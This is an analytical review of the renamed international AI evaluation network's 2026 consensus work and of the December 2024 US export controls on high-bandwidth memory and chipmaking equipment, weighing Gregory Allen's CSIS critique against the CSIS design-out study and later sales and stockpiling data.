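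The Network also changed its name at the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed on 9 December 2025 that the Network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "Safety" but describes the joint tests well, since all three were mainly about how to measure. The UK became the Network's coordinator. Under Allen and Adamson's rule, it had earned the role by helping to lead every joint test, though the announcement doesn't give that as the reason.

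American officials still had influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and notes that the February list reflects many of the American centre's efforts. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the list's eight points, which include deciding what a test is for before running it and reporting enough for others to repeat it. Members had not agreed on how much information to share or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

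The Network, since renamed and now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. The document is for outside organisations that test models, and it builds on an American guide from NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep results comparable, including the settings and scoring choices that had made the first Singaporean and American scores differ in 2024.

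Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions. Canada's paper argues for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. The members' next task is to agree on how to test AI agents. The network still has only ten members, so no country has yet had to take the competence test that Allen and Adamson proposed.

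## The December 2024 export controls on memory and chipmaking equipment

On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department issued the Biden administration's third major round of chip export controls on China. The rounds of October 2022 and October 2023 had restricted AI processors and the machines that make them, but Chinese companies could still buy most of the high-bandwidth memory that such processors need.

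In CSIS's December report, Allen counts eight changes to the export controls. His argument depends mostly on three of them: the new control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a wider foreign direct product rule with exemptions for allies, and a licence exception for certain Chinese factories. The Commerce Department also put more types of chipmaking machine under country-wide and end-use controls, added 140 organisations to the Entity List, and gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for in orders.

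### How the memory control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a measure that would cover HBM but not ordinary memory. It chose *memory bandwidth density*, the gigabytes a memory stack can transfer per second divided by the stack's area in square millimetres. Dividing by area stops chip designers from avoiding the control by using more, smaller stacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), sets the threshold for the country-wide control at 2, not 3.3 as Allen writes. The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded 2. Allen's figure comes from an exception to the control, set out in the bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. The exception lets an American or allied company send stacks below 3.3 to China without applying for a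 licence, but only directly to the site that will package them. The designer of the finished product must have bought the stacks directly, and that product generally can't be a controlled AI chip.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 100–125 | 2.05–2.56 | Licence or exception |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | Licence, presumption of denial |
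| HBM4 | 2,048 | 136 | 15 | Licence, presumption of denial |

The HBM2 bandwidth is the peak from Kevin Tran's presentation for SK Hynix, and the area is a guess from The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*. That trade publication estimates 3.1 for HBM2, which implies a faster stack but still falls between the two thresholds. The manufacturer Micron gives the HBM2E figures in *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, and ServeTheHome reported SK Hynix's figures for HBM4.

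Allen was therefore right that some HBM2 could still go to China, as officials told CSIS they intended. But his account makes HBM2 sound exempt from the country-wide control, when a seller needs a licence unless the sale meets every condition of the exception.

Allen also explains why Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, a weakened AI chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules, even though it contains HBM3, which is well above the threshold. As the reason, he quotes a sentence from the rule under which the control "does include" HBM permanently attached to a certain kind of logic chip. The quotation is accurate, but it doesn't support an exemption. It seems to refer to the small interface chip at the bottom of a memory stack, which doesn't make the stack a processor. Allen's conclusion is still right, because the preceding sentence in the rule excludes products that combine memory and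 logic if their main function is processing.

That exclusion created a loophole. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. This evidence is indirect, and the incentive to try something similar remains.

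### A product rule for almost any machine

The new product rule is broader than the two older forms. A listed type of foreign chipmaking machine can now fall under American law if it *contains* a chip made with American equipment.

A South Korean company that builds an advanced etching machine in South Korea now needs an American licence to sell it to China if the chip that controls the machine comes from a Taiwanese factory with some American tools. Nearly every chipmaking machine contains chips, and American tools are so common in chip factories that the bureau told exporters to presume a machine with a chip in it meets this condition. Allen calls this a remarkable expansion that could conceivably cover every chipmaking machine on Earth.

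The rule has two forms. One covers the most advanced machines, for any buyer in China. The other covers a much longer list of equipment, but only for certain organisations on the Entity List. The law firm Covington counted 16 such organisations, including affiliates of SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors.

Allen didn't expect Chinese toolmakers to obey the rule. He thought it would mainly affect companies exposed to penalties in American courts, including American toolmakers with factories abroad. In CSIS's November study, he found that the three largest American toolmakers were shipping a growing share of their China sales from other countries. Their sales to China were 1.1 times American equipment exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid the controls. Under the new rule, shipping from Malaysia,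 for example, no longer avoids them.

Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries are exempt. Allen presents this mainly as a reward for adopting controls equivalent to American ones, but the rule is more generous. It exempts the 33 countries by name because, according to the bureau, their governments belong to international export-control groups and have the authority to restrict the important machines, but they may not use that authority. Countries off the list, such as South Korea, can earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Allen saw that as an incentive for South Korea to join the others, though he thought it might prefer to stay under the American rule to give China less reason to retaliate.

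The exemption also depends on where a machine ships from. A Dutch company is exempt when it exports from the Netherlands, but may still need an American licence to export from Singapore. Allen thought this would discourage companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from moving abroad to escape controls at home.

The biggest gap in the controls is in older lithography machines. Government sources told CSIS that the rule would restrict only the better *immersion* machines, a type that prints through a layer of water. With a less capable one, a factory can still print a fine pattern in several passes, though this is slower and causes more defects. SMIC used repeated passes to make 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced type. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, ASML sold most of its immersion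 machines to China in 2024. In June 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* reported that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers were still acquiring older immersion machines.

### The exception for restricted fabrication facilities

The licence exception is for factories that are on the Entity List but don't currently make advanced chips. Suppliers can sell these factories older types of equipment, but must notify the bureau 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment to make advanced chips. If they learn that it is, they must tell the bureau within one business day.

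At first, only XMC, a memory maker in Wuhan, qualified. Its parent, YMTC, had been on the Entity List since December 2022, and XMC was reportedly Huawei's main partner for manufacturing HBM. Industry sources told CSIS that XMC was also arguably the most important channel through which YMTC had kept buying American equipment. Allen objects that XMC could buy machines for older chips and later use them to make HBM, and that punishing it then would not get the machines back.

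Allen concedes that XMC had not been on the list before December 2024, so the new arrangement was technically stricter for it. He doesn't discuss the reporting conditions, which would at least give officials a record of what XMC had bought. But the yearly confirmation comes from a supplier that has an interest in keeping XMC as a customer, and he gives evidence that Chinese buyers had deceived suppliers before.

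### Allen's case against slow, complicated rules

Allen doesn't think the controls had failed. He reports that SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. The head of DeepSeek had said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Allen thinks the controls would have had a much greater effect if Washington had acted faster.

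Reuters reported in late July 2024 that controls on HBM were likely, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August. The bureau issued the rules in December and still gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with most of them. Grunewald and Akula later published figures that support Allen's complaint. They reported that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung while the controls were pending, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month.

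Grunewald and Akula calculate that the stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, at eight stacks per chip. They don't seem to allow for defects here, although elsewhere they assume that only 70 per cent of finished chips work. At that rate, the stockpile would yield about 1.1 million working chips.

Allen also criticizes the department for leaving CXMT, China's strongest maker of ordinary computer memory, off the Entity List. In his view, CXMT was one of only two Chinese companies with a credible way to make advanced HBM. It reportedly expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a very attractive customer for toolmakers. Allen cites an unconfirmed trade-press report that Japan had argued for leaving CXMT off the list. Grunewald and Akula also blame Japanese lobbying, on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron.

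Allen also discusses *advisory opinions*, in which the bureau tells a company how the rules apply to its case, such as whether a factory counts as advanced. Other departments generally have no say in them. Industry sources told CSIS that these opinions had greatly increased legal sales of equipment to China, but outsiders can't check this because the bureau rarely publishes them. The rule gives the opinions an important role when a factory making older chips is physically connected to an advanced one. Exporters must treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise, and the bureau directs them to ask for an opinion.

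Allen concludes that fast, simple and frequently updated controls would work better than elaborate ones that arrive late. The United States had updated its controls once a year, while Chinese buyers reacted within weeks.

The bureau defends the controls' complexity in the rule itself, saying that it calibrated them to avoid disrupting global supply chains and that calibrated controls tend to be more complex. A simple country-wide ban would also stop harmless trade. Moving faster would leave less time to persuade allies, and officials told Allen that the new limits on equipment for printing in several passes would work best if allies adopted them. Grunewald and Akula acknowledge this trade-off and would still put speed first. Either way, some of the delay looks avoidable, because the talks with allies were already over when the bureau published the rule, and it could have required compliance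 with the HBM control that day.

### The dispute inside CSIS

The month before, CSIS had published two studies that disagreed over whether equipment controls backfire. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich of CSIS's economics programme, argued that they do. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that stood to lose sales, funded that study. RAND funded the other, by Allen, which Reinsch had read in draft.

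Reinsch and his co-authors call the problem *design-out*. Controls make American suppliers look unreliable, so Chinese factories switch to machines from China or from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. They switch even when no rule covers a machine, because they worry that a later one will. American companies then have less revenue to spend on research.

According to the CSIS study, domestic makers' share of chipmaking tools in China rose from 21 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023. Chinese toolmakers won 47 per cent of the equipment tenders from Chinese chip foundries between January and August 2023. Some companies told CSIS that officials were pressing Chinese factories to buy from an approved list of domestic suppliers.

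Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for each type of equipment, including Chinese EUV machines before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had put no export controls on that equipment. By Allen's count, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023. The three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate.

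The 40 per cent and 9.6 per cent figures may measure different things. Allen's figure is a share of spending by all customers in China, including foreign-owned factories. Reinsch and his co-authors describe theirs as a share of tools, and they note that Chinese tools are much cheaper. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Allen also cites an estimate of 15 per cent from Bernstein, an investment research firm.

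Allen accepts that the controls made China more eager to replace American tools. But he notes that in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, YMTC already had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time on removing American technology. This supports Reinsch's point that fear of future rules is enough to drive customers away. It also supports Allen's view that relaxing the rules would not bring them back, since China could never be sure they would stay relaxed. He adds that wanting to replace foreign machines doesn't mean China can, and that the 2022 controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

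Allen argues that lost sales aren't always a reason to export, using the example of selling nuclear submarines to China. American shipyards would earn more, but China would copy the submarines and keep building its own. The comparison works best for machines that only one country or company can supply. Reinsch and his co-authors already favour controlling those, and give EUV as an example. It works less well for etching or deposition machines, which China can also buy from Japan. Both sides want allies to apply the same controls to these machines, but they disagree about what Washington should do if allies won't. Reinsch and his co-authors would limit further controls, while Allen warns that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

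In a later report in the same series, on chip-design software, CSIS's economics programme rated weak enforcement and shortages of skilled workers as bigger threats than design-out. The design-out argument may therefore apply more to some parts of the industry than to others.

### Why stockpiling makes both studies hard to read

Chinese factories were buying machines early because they expected to lose access to them. In the first quarter of 2024, China provided 45 per cent of the major Western toolmakers' revenue, nearly double its share a year earlier. That July, the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less for a while as they absorbed the machines they already had.

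Stockpiling weakens Allen's evidence on revenue. If a Chinese factory buys three years' worth of American machines in one year, American sales rise even if the factory never intends to buy another. Stockpiling also lowers Chinese toolmakers' share of spending, because the extra foreign machines inflate the total. Allen himself says that early buying is the most likely explanation for the growth in foreign toolmakers' sales to China.

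Stockpiling also complicates the argument made by Reinsch and his co-authors. They treat rising sales by Japanese and Dutch companies as a sign that those companies are replacing American ones, but a factory building up a stockpile would buy more from everyone. They acknowledge that stockpiling lifted some American sales but argue that these would have grown faster without design-out. Their evidence is what companies told CSIS, and those companies had an interest in saying so.

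Sales after the rush are a better test. China provided 36 per cent of Applied Materials' revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). TrendForce puts the share at 28 per cent for the company's 2025 financial year and 25 per cent for that year's last quarter. The fall is consistent with stockpiling having inflated the earlier figures, but Chinese competition could also have caused it. Gary Dickerson, the company's chief executive, said new trade rules had shrunk the market it could sell to.

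Chinese toolmakers have grown. According to a 2026 article in American Affairs, the era of "Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has arrived. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects controls to give Chinese factories another reason to buy from domestic suppliers, but also expects more state investment and subsidies. Both sides of the dispute expected Chinese toolmakers to grow, so growth alone doesn't show which side is right.

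### Memory and chip sales since the rules

Allen predicted that Huawei would have to settle for HBM2 or smuggled memory. The stockpile delayed this, and in early 2026 Huawei was still mainly using Samsung memory from it. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend on Chinese production. Grunewald and Akula's best guess is that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM units in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's 2022 H100. They call the estimate highly uncertain but expect production to fall far short of demand.

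Memory may not be the only limit on Huawei's output. The American Enterprise Institute also describes that output as small, but attributes this to the ban on EUV machines, which affects the processors themselves. Both explanations could be true, and it isn't clear which shortage would stop production first.

Allen's warning about CXMT has held up fairly well. By February 2026 CXMT was making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was reportedly skipping the next generation and aiming to be three to four years behind the leaders. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to expand or improve. Much of that equipment came from Dutch, American and Japanese companies. In May 2025 the bureau was reportedly considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, but it seems to have shelved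 the idea during trade talks with China. In November 2025 the bureau also suspended for a year a rule directly relevant to Allen's complaint about shell companies. The rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones.

Allen expected the memory control to help Nvidia, because Chinese rivals would lose their supply of HBM while Nvidia could still get it for the H20. He thought China's anti-monopoly investigation of the company, announced a week after the rules, would matter more. But in April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the H20 now needed an export licence, and in July it said US officials had promised to grant licences.

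The Trump administration later decided to let China buy the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below limits on processing power and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second). The presumption of denial remains for chips that reach China from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies abroad, according to the Federal Register (2026).

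As a result, a Chinese company may be able to get a licence for an H200 containing advanced HBM, while Huawei can't buy the same memory for its own chips. This fits the aim of keeping Chinese customers buying from Nvidia, which was part of the administration's reasoning. It fits less well with the aim Allen described in 2024, which was to deny China the computing power for advanced AI, whoever made the chips.
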